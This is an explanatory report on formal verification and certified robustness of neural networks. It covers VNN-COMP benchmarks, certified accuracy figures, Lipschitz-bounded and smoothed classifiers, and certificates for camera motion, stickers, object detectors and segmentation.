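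Databases and computer networks offer cleaner specifications. *NN4SysBench* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2024) collects neural networks used inside computer systems. One kind, a learned index, predicts where a record sits in a database, and the specification limits how far off the prediction can be. Another estimates how many records a query will return. Its specifications include monotonicity, meaning that a larger input must produce a larger estimate. A third picks the quality of a video stream. In the competition's version of the benchmark, α,β-CROWN proved all 194 specifications, while SuperSimple, which never splits, proved 26.

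In control, a specification can cover every state a system might be in, within stated limits. The cersyve benchmark concerns a learned function that marks some states as safe. The verifier must show that every marked state respects the safety constraints and that the system never leaves the marked region once inside it. Another benchmark, LSNC-ReLU, concerns the simulated drone. Its designers trained a Lyapunov function, a quantity that should keep falling as the drone moves. If it does, the drone will settle down. α,β-CROWN proved 68 of the benchmark's 80 specifications and refuted the other 12. These successes involve only two to six inputs, so splitting the input range into small boxes is still practical.

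A specification borrowed from vision can fit malware detection poorly. One common approach draws a program's bytes as a greyscale picture and gives it to an image classifier. On the competition's malware networks, α,β-CROWN settled all 150 problems, and even SuperSimple settled 149. But when each pixel is a byte, making one pixel a level brighter changes the program, which may then do something else or not run at all. An attacker can also insert harmless instructions that shift every later byte and take the picture far outside any small norm ball. A certificate for slight changes in brightness is valid, but it covers few of the changes a malware author would make.

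Medical imaging has no benchmark in the 2026 contest, though *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) cites verification work in medical imaging, driving and power systems. A scan is a grid of brightness values, so researchers can reuse the specifications for photographs and require that a diagnosis, or the outline of an organ, stay the same when the pixels change slightly. The verifier cannot determine whether these changes resemble the differences between two hospitals' scanners, which is a medical question.

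### Why vision leads

Vision's lead has four plausible explanations: the form of its inputs, the ease of writing specifications, shared datasets, and tools built to suit it. These do not explain equally well why each of the other fields trails vision.

An image classifier suits bound propagation because it always takes the same number of inputs, and each is a brightness that a verifier can treat as continuous. Text is a poor fit because sentences vary in length and there is nothing halfway between two words. The safeNLP team avoided this problem by turning each sentence into an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers that represents it, and verifying only the small classifier that takes 30 such numbers as input. Recordings are a better fit because they consist of continuous measurements, but their length also varies. Some speech networks are recurrent, meaning that they process a sequence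 step by step and carry information forward. Newcomb and Ochoa describe how a verifier can "unroll" such a network by copying the recurrent layer for each time step, which produces a much larger ordinary network.

Flight data suit certification best. ACAS Xu has five continuous inputs, whereas a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072. The form of the inputs helps explain why text, and perhaps speech, lags behind vision, but it gives aviation an advantage over vision.

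Vision's dominance is better explained by how easy its specifications are to write. The α,β-CROWN team built its CIFAR-100 benchmark by picking test images at random and requiring each label to stay the same under small changes to the pixels. A script can produce thousands of such specifications, and its author needs to know nothing about the objects in the images. If the norm ball's radius ε is small enough, every image in the ball looks the same to a person, so all of them should get the same label.

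This shortcut fails in the other three fields. A small ball around a sentence's embedding may contain no other sentence, and a faithful paraphrase may lie outside it. Delaying a 1,000 Hz tone by half a millisecond turns every peak into a trough. This changes the recording by up to twice the wave's amplitude, yet a listener hears the same tone. A faint hiss is a far smaller change, but a listener can hear it in a silent passage.

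In aviation, engineers have to state which outputs would be wrong, which takes expertise and doesn't scale. The main ACAS Xu benchmark of 2026 still uses the ten properties that *Reluplex* published in 2017. Collins Aerospace, an equipment maker, wrote several kinds of specification for its networks that predict how long a component will last. Some of them give ranges in which the prediction must fall under given conditions. The effort of writing good specifications probably explains more of the gap than the other three reasons do.

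Shared datasets matter too, mainly because they come with an agreed way to use them. At least 7 of the 12 vision benchmarks draw on standard collections such as MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so results from different groups are comparable. Text also has a popular dataset, a collection of IMDB film reviews, but according to the safeNLP team, earlier researchers used so many different combinations of embeddings, sentence alterations and training methods that their results were hard to compare. The team also objected that film reviews have little to do with safety, so it chose medical queries and questions asking a chatbot whether it is human. In aviation, realistic examples are hard to get, and Collins Aerospace says it contributed its networks to give verification researchers one.

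The tools suit small ReLU networks better than image models. All 13 verifiers settled at least some problems on both safeNLP and ACAS Xu, which use plain ReLU networks. Nine did so on CIFAR-100, six on the vision transformers and two on the apparent speech benchmark. A field whose best models are large transformers is therefore at a disadvantage even if its specifications are good. The tools' range is widening, though. *NNV3* (2026) extends one verifier to new architectures and domains, including video and graph neural networks.

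The people who build verifiers also influence which benchmarks the contest includes. They vote on the benchmarks and have little reason to favour one that their own tool cannot read. The α,β-CROWN team alone proposed or helped propose 7 of the 24 regular benchmarks, 4 of them in vision.

Until 2026, the contest's file format, VNN-LIB, was also an obstacle for other fields. It could describe a box of inputs and a condition on the outputs, which is enough for an image classifier, but it handled other kinds of specification badly, so proposers from other fields had to alter their networks to fit. The power-grid team built the trigonometric formulas for the physical limits into the network itself. The team behind the taxiing benchmark added a connection that copies the inputs to the output, so that a condition could refer to both. Lin and colleagues found that existing verifiers had limited support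 for networks in computer systems, so they made a compatible version of their benchmark. For the learned index, this meant replacing a tree of small networks with one larger network.

Version 2.0 of the format allows specifications that involve several networks, or several runs of the same one, and the mix of benchmarks has already begun to shift. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, list 25 benchmarks, 11 of which concern vision under the same grouping. The 2026 contest kept all of these and added five, one of which consists of image classifiers. The other four exist only in the new format. Two of them concern ACAS Xu, one a car's cruise control and one, apparently, speech.

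## How robust can an image classifier be proved to be?

On CIFAR-10, the best networks provably classify about two thirds of the test images correctly even when every pixel value changes by up to 2/255. At 8/255, the share is between 35% and 40%. On ImageNet, which has larger images and a thousand classes, the best Lipschitz-bounded network certifies 41% of the test images at an L2 radius of 36/255. These figures depend on the dataset, norm and radius, and comparing them across norms requires a conversion.

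### Certified accuracy in the L∞ norm

VNN-COMP 2026 included a benchmark called Challenging Certified Training, built from six networks trained with MTL-IBP, which combines interval bounds with attacks. Four classify CIFAR-10 images, and two classify images from TinyImageNet, a collection of 64 × 64 photographs in 200 classes. The MTL-IBP figures below come from Ladner and colleagues, and the rest come from *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, which introduces a method called AD-CERT. This method uses interval bounds and also trains the network to match, on attacked images, the predictions that an adversarially trained "teacher" makes on clean ones.

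| Dataset | L∞ radius | Method | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | AD-CERT | 99.25% | 98.53% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | AD-CERT | 98.85% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 83.54% | 66.04% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 57.19% | 35.49% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | SortNet | 54.84% | 40.39% |
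| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 41.21% | 27.81% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | MTL-IBP, wide network | 41.89% | 28.35% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | AD-CERT | 40.06% | 28.19% |

Certification is close to solved for handwritten digits, even when every pixel may change by 30% of the full brightness range, but not for colour photographs. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, plain interval training reaches a certified accuracy of 35.28% in the same comparison, so years of refinement have improved ReLU networks by about half a percentage point. SortNet does better at this radius because its architecture has a built-in Lipschitz limit, unlike an ordinary ReLU network. At 2/255, however, it certifies only 56.94%, well behind the ReLU networks.

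### Certified accuracy in the L2 norm

Lipschitz-bounded networks hold most of the records for deterministic certification in the L2 norm. Until recently they were small, often with no more than 32 million parameters, and enlarging them brought little benefit. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) describes a design scaled to two billion parameters. Its closest predecessor is BRONet, from *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025).

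| Dataset | L2 radius | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | LipNeXt, extra data | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 | LipNeXt, extra data | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 36/255 | LipNeXt, extra data | 63.6% | 55.2% |
| TinyImageNet | 36/255 | LipNeXt | 45.5% | 35.0% |
| ImageNet | 36/255 | BRONet, extra data | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| ImageNet | 36/255 | LipNeXt | 57.0% | 41.2% |
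| ImageNet | 1 | LipNeXt | 41.0% | 22.4% |

("Extra data" means additional training images from a generative model.)

Both designs rely on orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every vector. Their Lipschitz constant is exactly 1, so the product over many layers also stays at 1. Lai and colleagues obtain such a matrix W from an unrestricted matrix V:

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

This W reverses every direction spanned by the columns of V and leaves the perpendicular directions unchanged, so it preserves lengths and training can adjust V freely. Instead of using such a formula, LipNeXt multiplies the current matrix at each training step by a matrix very close to a rotation, then removes the accumulated error after every pass through the data.

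An image network also has to combine information from neighbouring positions, normally with convolutions (small weighted sums that slide across the image). Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel, with edges that wrap around, preserves all distances only if it has one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image. LipNeXt therefore shifts some of its features by one position in each direction and uses orthogonal matrices to mix features.

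On ImageNet, larger networks reach higher certified accuracy. In tests on 400 of its classes at a radius of 1, widening a 32-layer network from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. On CIFAR-10, which has far fewer images, enlarging a network from 64 to 256 million parameters raised ordinary accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered certified accuracy at a radius of 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting, and the generated images largely eliminated it.

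On ImageNet, LipNeXt beats BRONet by only half a point at radius 36/255, though it does so without BRONet's two million generated images. Its advantage is much clearer at larger radii. BRONet certifies 21.6% of images at 108/255 (about 0.42), while LipNeXt certifies slightly more at radius 1. Some of that difference comes from training, since Hu and colleagues trained a separate network for the larger radius.

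Randomised smoothing still certifies more ImageNet images than Lipschitz-bounded networks at radius 1, a customary test for smoothing. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues certified 37% of test images at that radius, with an ordinary accuracy of 57%, and 49% at radius 0.5. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) reached 71% at radius 0.5 by using a diffusion model to remove the added noise before classifying the image. LipNeXt, like other Lipschitz-bounded networks, needs only a single run to certify an image and has no sampling error. But on accuracy alone, a user who has enough computing power for the sampling has little reason to prefer a Lipschitz-bounded network on ImageNet.

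A Lipschitz certificate also depends on the program computing the constant correctly. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) took an MNIST network with no robustness training and repeatedly halved the weights of one layer while doubling those of the next. These changes cancel out, but a bug in an earlier certifier made it compute far too small a constant. The certifier reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an L2 radius of 1.58, but Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images.

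### Converting between the norms

The two tables don't show that LipNeXt, with 81.7% on CIFAR-10, is more robust than the MTL-IBP network, with 66.04%, because their certificates cover different sets of images and neither set contains the other. An L∞ radius of 2/255 lets all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image change by two brightness levels at once. An L2 radius of 36/255 lets a single value change by 36 levels, or 1,296 values change by one level each.

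Dividing the radius of an L2 certificate by √d, where d is the number of values in the image, converts it into an L∞ certificate. For CIFAR-10, √d is about 55.4, so LipNeXt's certified accuracy of 55.8% at an L2 radius of 108/255 also holds at an L∞ radius of 1.95/255. The MTL-IBP network certifies 66.04% at 2/255, a slightly harder test, without any generated training images. In the other direction, an L∞ certificate of 2/255 guarantees an L2 radius of only 2/255, because an attacker could put the whole L2 change into one value. Each kind of network does best in the norm it was trained for.

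The same L2 radius also permits a much fainter overall change in a large image than in a small one. An ImageNet photograph at the usual 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. An L2 radius of 36/255 allows 1,296 of them to change by one brightness level, which is less than 1% of the image, compared with 42% for CIFAR-10. Even a radius of 1 corresponds to an L∞ radius of only about two thirds of a level. The drop from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet in the table would therefore be larger if the radius grew with the image.

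### Loose proofs and real fragility

Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack bracket a network's true robustness. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* gives both for the same seven-layer networks, using AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. These are its CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet figures, all in the L∞ norm:

| Dataset and radius | Network | Accuracy | Under attack | Certified |
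|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | teacher | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | teacher | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | teacher | 46.78% | 33.16% | about 0% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | AD-CERT | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% |

The difference between the first two percentages in each row is the share of images for which the attack found a counterexample, so it measures real fragility. The difference between the last two is the share of images whose robustness is undecided, because either the proof may be too loose or the attack too weak.

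For the teachers, almost everything is undecided. The "about 0%" is an estimate from a small trial in which the verifier failed on all of the first ten images, with 1,000 seconds for each. A network that withstands AutoAttack on 72% of images is very unlikely to have true robustness near zero, so the estimate is low because the verifier is too weak. For AD-CERT on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the attack broke 10.8% of images and only 3.3% remained undecided. At 8/255, the figures are 17.0% and 0.9%. A perfect verifier would therefore add less than one percentage point to the certified accuracy at 8/255, and doing much better would require more robust networks.

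Certified training has narrowed the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack partly by reducing robustness. The teachers have higher accuracy under attack than their certified students on both photographic datasets, by 5.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The weight on the interval bounds controls this trade-off. Reducing it on TinyImageNet raised both ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack. Certified accuracy also rose at first, because the network was becoming more robust, but fell sharply once the verifier could no longer prove that robustness.

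Attack results can be a poor guide to which network is easier to certify. In one controlled comparison on CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 2/255, CC-DIST had higher accuracy under attack than AD-CERT (69.97% against 68.38%) but lower certified accuracy (59.80% against 65.20%).

### What complete verifiers can handle

The undecided cases take a lot of computing time. To build the Challenging Certified Training benchmark, its designer ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of the six networks. Of these 60,000 attempts, 2,994 reached the 1,000-second limit without an answer, using more than 800 hours of computing in total. Almost half of these timeouts came from the wide CIFAR-10 network at 2/255.

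The benchmark has 60 problems, ten per network, chosen to include easy cases, slow ones and 18 that had timed out. In the contest, where the rules limit a benchmark of this size to an average of six minutes per problem, α,β-CROWN settled 38, proving 27 and refuting 11. The minimal entry SuperSimple also refuted 11 but proved none, so α,β-CROWN's additional methods added proofs but no refutations. Many of the unsettled images are therefore probably robust, but this isn't certain. On SoundnessBench, whose designers hid counterexamples from standard attacks, α,β-CROWN found 45 and SuperSimple found none.

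The number of parameters in a network is a bad predictor of how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 specifications for the contest's largest vision network, VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters. Some of these specifications let just one pixel change, while others cover changes to all 150,528 input values. The result shows that bound propagation can run on a network of this size, but 18 problems are far too few to measure VGG-16's certified accuracy.

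Vision transformers give a better idea of where complete verification currently stops. They cut an image into square patches and relate the patches to one another through attention, which multiplies quantities that all depend on the input and so makes bounds loose. The α,β-CROWN team shrank two of them for its benchmark:

| | First transformer | Second transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 2 | 3 |
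| Attention heads per layer | 3 | 3 |
| Patches per CIFAR-10 image | 4 | 16 |
| Training | attacks only | attacks, with a slight weight on interval bounds |
| Accuracy | 59.78% | 62.21% |

The team also replaced the usual layer normalisation, which rescales values separately for each input, with batch normalisation, which is a fixed linear step after training. The specifications require the label to stay the same for all perturbations within an L∞ radius of 1/255, half the smaller CIFAR-10 radius in the certified-training results.

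Even so, α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of the 200 problems within 100 seconds each. The team had already removed the images that an attack could break and those that simple linear bounds could prove, so this 61.5% is not a certified accuracy. ACT's untested proofs for all 200 would be a large advance if correct, but ACT also received penalties for ten wrong or unsupported answers on other benchmarks. A standard vision transformer has at least 12 layers and divides an ImageNet photograph into 196 patches, so complete verifiers are still far from handling the models people use.

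### How much depends on the training seed

Papers on certified training usually rank methods by a difference of a few percentage points, often from one training run per method. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* tested how much the result of such a run depends on the random seed, the number from which a program derives the initial weights and other random choices. Its two authors trained ten copies of a small residual network on MNIST, changing only the seed, and stopped each run when test accuracy reached 99.4%. They then gave α,β-CROWN five minutes per image to certify the first 100 test images. They repeated the experiment with networks that detect frost in pictures of the surface of Mars.

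| Dataset | L∞ radius | Mean certified share | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points |

The MNIST networks had nearly identical accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.057 points, but the share of images certified differed by as much as 83 points between the best and worst seeds. The study compares this spread with the largest improvements claimed in 11 papers on certified robustness, including those by Lai and colleagues and Hu and colleagues. Those improvements range from 2.04 to 9.85 points, and none of the 11 papers gives confidence intervals.

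The MNIST effect is clearly real, because seeds that did well on the first 50 images also did well on the other 50, with a correlation of at least 96.6%. On the Mars pictures the correlation fell as low as 31.1%. The study concludes that a seed's good results may not carry over to new data, but a simpler explanation is the small sample. With 100 images and a true rate of one half, chance alone can produce a standard deviation of about five percentage points, close to what the study measured at most of the Mars radii.

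A more serious limitation is that all these networks had ordinary training, which doesn't aim to make them provable. At a radius where the verifier barely succeeds or barely fails, small differences in the weights can decide many cases at once. Certified training tightens the bounds that verification uses, so its results probably vary less. The experiment therefore shows that researchers need to measure the spread across seeds for their own method before they claim a small lead, but not that the 11 published improvements are illusory.

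AD-CERT beats the best earlier ReLU results on the two photographic datasets by an average of only 0.37 points. MTL-IBP's score on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 differs by more than four times that much between training set-ups, from 64.41% in the comparison that accompanies AD-CERT to 66.04% for the networks that Ladner and colleagues describe. Without repeated runs, the order of the leading ReLU methods is uncertain, though a gap as large as SortNet's at 8/255 is harder to attribute to chance.

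A certificate applies to a network's exact weights, so it remains valid however much results vary between random seeds. A team that needs one robust classifier can reasonably train ten with different seeds and keep the best. It should then measure that network's certified accuracy on images not used to choose it, because its score on the original images will tend to be too high.

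## What can be proved about object detectors and about realistic changes to a scene?

The certificates for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet cover small changes to pixel values, with each pixel free to vary on its own. Haze, a sticker on a sign or a bump to the camera changes some pixels by large amounts, and those pixels change together in a pattern that depends on the scene. Researchers can certify against such changes too, but the deterministic proofs so far cover small ranges of these changes and networks much simpler than those in cars and robots.

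### Why pixel noise is a poor model

If a camera turns just enough to move a sharp edge between black and white by one pixel, every pixel along the edge changes from 0 to 1. An L∞ ball of radius 8/255 around the original picture does not contain the shifted one. The smallest ball that does has radius 1, and it contains nearly every possible image, so no useful classifier could be robust on it.

Pixel distance is also a bad guide to how much harm a change does. *M-WAM* (2026) tested several robot-control networks in simulation, once with image brightness multiplied by 0.3 and once with the camera 5 cm higher. The dimming lowers a white pixel by about 178 of its 255 levels, yet the networks' task success fell by only 6 to 12 percentage points. With the higher camera, task success fell by 6.6 points for the paper's own network and by 39 to 57 points for the competing networks.

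### Turning a physical change into a specification

Uniform haze is an easy case. If t is the thickness of the haze and a its brightness, a crude model replaces each pixel xᵢ by

xᵢ′ = (1 − t)xᵢ + ta.

With a = 0.8 and t up to 0.3, a black pixel can rise by 0.24, or 61 levels. This is far outside the usual norm balls, but the specification has only one unknown, t, however large the image is. Adding the formula as a layer in front of the classifier makes t the verifier's input instead of the pixels. The layer is linear in t and adds no looseness itself. If the bounds become loose in later layers, the verifier can split the range of t into shorter pieces.

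*GSmooth* (2022) compares several methods of this kind. Semanify-NN adds such a preprocessing layer, DeepG computes linear bounds on the altered image, and VeriVis checks every possible outcome of a change when the number of outcomes is finite. Randomised smoothing also works here, with noise added to the physical parameter instead of the pixels. *TSS* (2020) used it to obtain the first nontrivial certificates on ImageNet against some of these changes.

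Separate certificates for two changes to an image don't cover both changes at once. If one proof covers haze on an upright image and another covers rotation in clear air, neither covers a rotated image in haze. Covering the combination requires a specification with two parameters that vary together, which multiplies the number of pieces to check. Duong, Nguyen and colleagues study such pairs of changes in *Verifying neural network robustness with dual perturbations*, presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2026.

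### Moving the camera

Suppose a camera turns sideways by an angle ψ. Let f be its focal length, measured in pixels. A pixel that lies a columns from the centre then shows what used to lie

f · tan(ψ + arctan(a/f))

columns from the centre. With f = 100, the central pixel takes its colour from 1.7 columns away at 1° and from 8.7 columns away at 5°. On the way it may pass from black to white and back to grey, so its value is a crooked curve in ψ.

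Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, enclose each such curve between straight lines. They first fit a line under a sample of points on the curve. The line may rise above the curve between the samples, so they compute how far it could overshoot. If the overshoot J changes by at most L per degree, then on an interval of width h from ψ₁ to ψ₂

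J ≤ (J(ψ₁) + J(ψ₂))/2 + Lh/2.

If there is no overshoot at either end, L = 2 and h = 0.01°, then the line is at most 0.01 too high, so lowering it by 0.01 makes it a sound lower bound. A verifier can then process the lines for all pixels together, as functions of the same angle.

Turning the camera works this way for any scene. Moving the camera is harder, because near objects shift more than distant ones and may hide them. Durand and colleagues therefore assume a flat scene, such as a road sign or a marking on the ground, with nothing in front of it. They tested networks from VNN-COMP on 100 images per dataset. The traffic sign images come from GTSRB, a German dataset with 43 classes.

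| Camera movement | MNIST certified | CIFAR-10 certified | Traffic signs certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll, up to 5° | 61% | 69% | 0% |
| Pitch, up to 5° | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Yaw, up to 5° | 25% | 7% | 0% |
| Forward, up to 1 m | 50% | 21% | 0% |
| Sideways, up to 1 m | 73% | 83% | 0% |
| Vertical, up to 1 m | 53% | 24% | 0% |

Certification works best for roll and sideways movement. Durand and colleagues point out that these produce plain rotations and shears, which training often includes. On MNIST, the certified share for yaw falls from 76% at 1° to 25% at 5° and 0% at 10°. A runway classifier in the same study did poorly even at 1°.

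Durand and colleagues take the low figures as evidence that the networks are fragile, which is probably partly right. But their bounds let each pixel vary somewhat independently at every angle, and this extra variation grows with the angle. Verification therefore also covers images that no camera position produces, so a network may be robust on an image that was not certified. Splitting the range of angles into smaller intervals would show how much of the drop comes from the bounds.

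There is independent evidence that the traffic-sign networks are fragile. They are binarised, meaning most of their weights and intermediate values can only be +1 or −1, which suits cheap hardware. A tiny change to the input can flip an intermediate value. VNN-COMP 2026 posed 45 problems about three of these networks, which have 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters, with L∞ radii from 1 to 15 brightness levels. No verifier proved robustness in any of the problems, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 36, although the best network recognises 96% of the German signs. The sample is effectively smaller than 45, because the problems concern only nine pairs of network and image, and a counterexample at one radius also counts at every larger radius.

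### What a hundredth of a millimetre means to a robot

The MetaRoom benchmark does not need a flat scene. For *Robustness Certification of Visual Perception Models via Camera Motion Smoothing*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022) simulated a 3 m by 3 m room with one of 20 household objects on a table in the middle. They recorded the room as a cloud of coloured points 2.5 mm apart, from which a program can render the view from any position. The test cameras stand 2.8 m away.

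The version in VNN-COMP uses images of 32 × 56 pixels and convolutional networks with 0.5 to 7.4 million parameters. The camera moves by tiny amounts, such as 0.00001 m along its line of sight or 0.00025° of rotation. The benchmark gives the lowest and highest value that each pixel takes during the movement. The verifier must prove that the label stays the same for every combination of values between these limits. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 specifications and refuted 6.

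The six counterexamples are not necessarily views that a camera could take. One number describes a camera's position along a line, but the specification lets 5,376 pixel values vary independently, so most images in the set don't correspond to any camera position.

A movement of 0.00001 m is a hundredth of a millimetre, about as much as an aluminium bracket half a metre long expands when it warms by one degree. When the object is 2.8 m away, this movement shifts its image by roughly a ten-thousandth of a pixel. Pixels can still change abruptly, because each one takes the colour of the nearest scanned point that lands on it, and a tiny movement can bring in a different point. But the spacing between the points is 250 times the camera's movement, so these jumps reflect the scan more than what a real camera would record.

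Robots face movements thousands of times larger. The 5 cm shift in *M-WAM* is 5,000 times the MetaRoom radius, and *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) tests robots with camera offsets of up to 12 cm and 12°. Covering 5 cm in both directions along one axis would take 5,000 MetaRoom-sized intervals, which could be feasible given enough time. Covering all three axes together would take 5,000³, or 125 billion, without including rotation. A verifier may well be able to handle larger intervals than the benchmark uses, but not large enough to make six-dimensional movement practical to certify.

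Smoothing can certify a radius of 0.1 m for camera movement, 10,000 times the radius in the contest. Hu and colleagues take the vote over views from 1,000 random camera positions. The radius formula is the same as for pixel noise, except that σ is a distance in metres. With σ = 0.1 m and two possible classes, the leading class needs a probability above 84% to certify 0.1 m. At 99% confidence, their best networks were certified to give the correct label within this radius on 81.7% of the 120 test images.

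*Robustness Verification for Perception Models against Camera Motion Perturbations*, which introduced deterministic proofs for MetaRoom, argues that a probabilistic certificate is not enough where safety is at stake, because it can be false. But more samples would reduce that risk, whereas a proof that covers only 0.00001 m is no use to a robot, however certain it is. The bigger obstacle for smoothing is that it needs a point cloud, which a robot entering an unfamiliar building doesn't have. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Pixel-Wise Smoothing for Certified Robustness Against Camera Motion Perturbations*, moved the noise from the camera's position to the pixels and certified about 80% of images with only 30% of the rendered views. Their method still needs a model of the scene.

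### Stickers

If an attacker puts a sticker on an object at a known place in the image, the specification is simple: the covered pixels may take any value from 0 to 1, and the others stay fixed. But a 32 × 32-pixel sticker fits into a 224 × 224-pixel photograph in 37,249 positions, and each would need its own proof.

A vote avoids this. The classifier labels 224 versions of the photograph, each showing only one vertical strip 19 pixels wide, and each label counts as one vote. A sticker 32 pixels wide touches at most 32 + 19 − 1 = 50 strips, so at worst it moves 50 votes from the leading class to the runner-up. A lead of more than 100 votes therefore proves that no single sticker of this width can change the answer, wherever it is and whatever is printed on it. The certificate is deterministic because the proof relies only on counting votes.

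*Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (2021) made such voting practical by using transformers, which can skip the hidden parts of an image. Prediction takes 2 to 5 times as long as with an ordinary ResNet, while earlier smoothing methods were up to a hundred times slower. Accuracy on clean images stayed close to that of ordinary networks. The guarantee holds only if the attacker uses one sticker of limited width, because two stickers far apart could touch twice as many strips.

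### What "robust" means for a detector

A detector has to find objects as well as name them. It typically proposes hundreds of boxes or more, each with a class and a confidence score, then drops the boxes with low scores and merges boxes that overlap. A specification might require that the detector still finds a pedestrian, that the box stays in the right place, or that the detector doesn't report a pedestrian where there is none, and proving one of these does not prove the others.

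The usual measure of a box's position is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together. A common rule counts an object as found if the IoU with the true box is at least 0.5. A verifier bounds the box's coordinates, so someone has to convert those bounds into a worst-case IoU. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025) derives formulas for this. Suppose two boxes share a corner, the true one measures x by y, and the predicted one is smaller, at x₁ by y₁. If each predicted side may change by ε, the worst IoU is

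(x₁ − ε)(y₁ − ε)/(xy).

A predicted box of 36 × 17 pixels has an IoU of 0.77 with a true box of 40 × 20 pixels, and a change of two pixels can lower it to 0.64. If the object looks a quarter as wide and a quarter as tall, the same change lowers the IoU from 0.77 to 0.32. A fixed limit on coordinate errors therefore guarantees much better overlap for nearby cars than for distant ones.

The contest's YOLO benchmark avoids the geometry. Its designers took YOLOv2, a well-known detector, replaced its main part with a much smaller network and reduced the input to 52 × 52 pixels, one sixty-fourth of the area of the usual 416 × 416. The network divides the image into 13 × 13 cells and proposes five boxes in each, 845 in all. Write sₖ for the confidence of box k, τ for the threshold, and mₖ for the lead of the correct class in that box. The specification then amounts to

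maxₖ min(sₖ(x′) − τ, mₖ(x′)) > 0 for every x′ in the perturbation set.

The property requires at least one box to still report the object, though it may be a different box for each altered image. α,β-CROWN proved 66 of the 72 problems, and no verifier found a counterexample. SuperSimple proved only 8, so most of these proofs needed more than plain linear bounds. The proofs are progress on a harder kind of output, but the property is weak because it sets no minimum overlap and allows any number of false detections. It also applies to the network's raw output, before the step that merges boxes.

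A second detector benchmark, CCTSDB-YOLO, has networks of about 100,000 parameters and only two inputs that vary. Four verifiers settled all 39 of its problems, with 11 proofs and 28 counterexamples. With so few varying inputs, it is feasible for a verifier to split their ranges finely.

In a car, other networks use the detector's output, for instance to predict where a pedestrian will walk. *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction* (2024) applied smoothing to one such network, EqMotion. In one driving scene, an attack on the observed positions moved EqMotion's forecast by more than 2 m, while the smoothed version's forecasts stayed within the certified bound under attack. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) bounds the actions that a robot's control network can choose when its view changes. A bound in metres or on a robot's action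 is often more useful than a proof that a label stays the same, because an engineer can compare it with the free space around the machine.

### Segmentation and video

A segmentation network assigns a label, such as road or pavement, to every pixel. For a 512 × 512 image and 20 classes, it returns 5.2 million scores, and a verifier has to bound all of them. Few applications need every label to stay fixed, so a sensible specification limits the share of pixels whose labels may change, or requires labels to stay fixed only in a particular region, such as the outline of a tumour.

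Conformal prediction runs the network on randomly altered images instead of bounding its layers. It draws 999 images from the perturbation set, records the largest change in any score for each one, and sorts these 999 values from smallest to largest. If another image is altered by the same random process, its largest change exceeds the 990th value with a probability of at most 1%. So, with at least 99% probability, all pixels whose top score leads the next highest by more than twice the 990th value keep their labels.

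Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues developed a conformal method for segmentation networks in a paper at NeurIPS 2025, and the verifier NNV now includes it. According to Ladner and colleagues, it scales better to large networks and inputs but gives only probabilistic guarantees. It scales better because it only has to run the network, whatever its design. Unlike a smoothing certificate, a conformal bound covers only random alterations and allows 1% of them to fail, and an attacker would look for that 1%. The method therefore suits sensor noise or vibration whose random behaviour engineers have measured, but it does not certify a network against attack.

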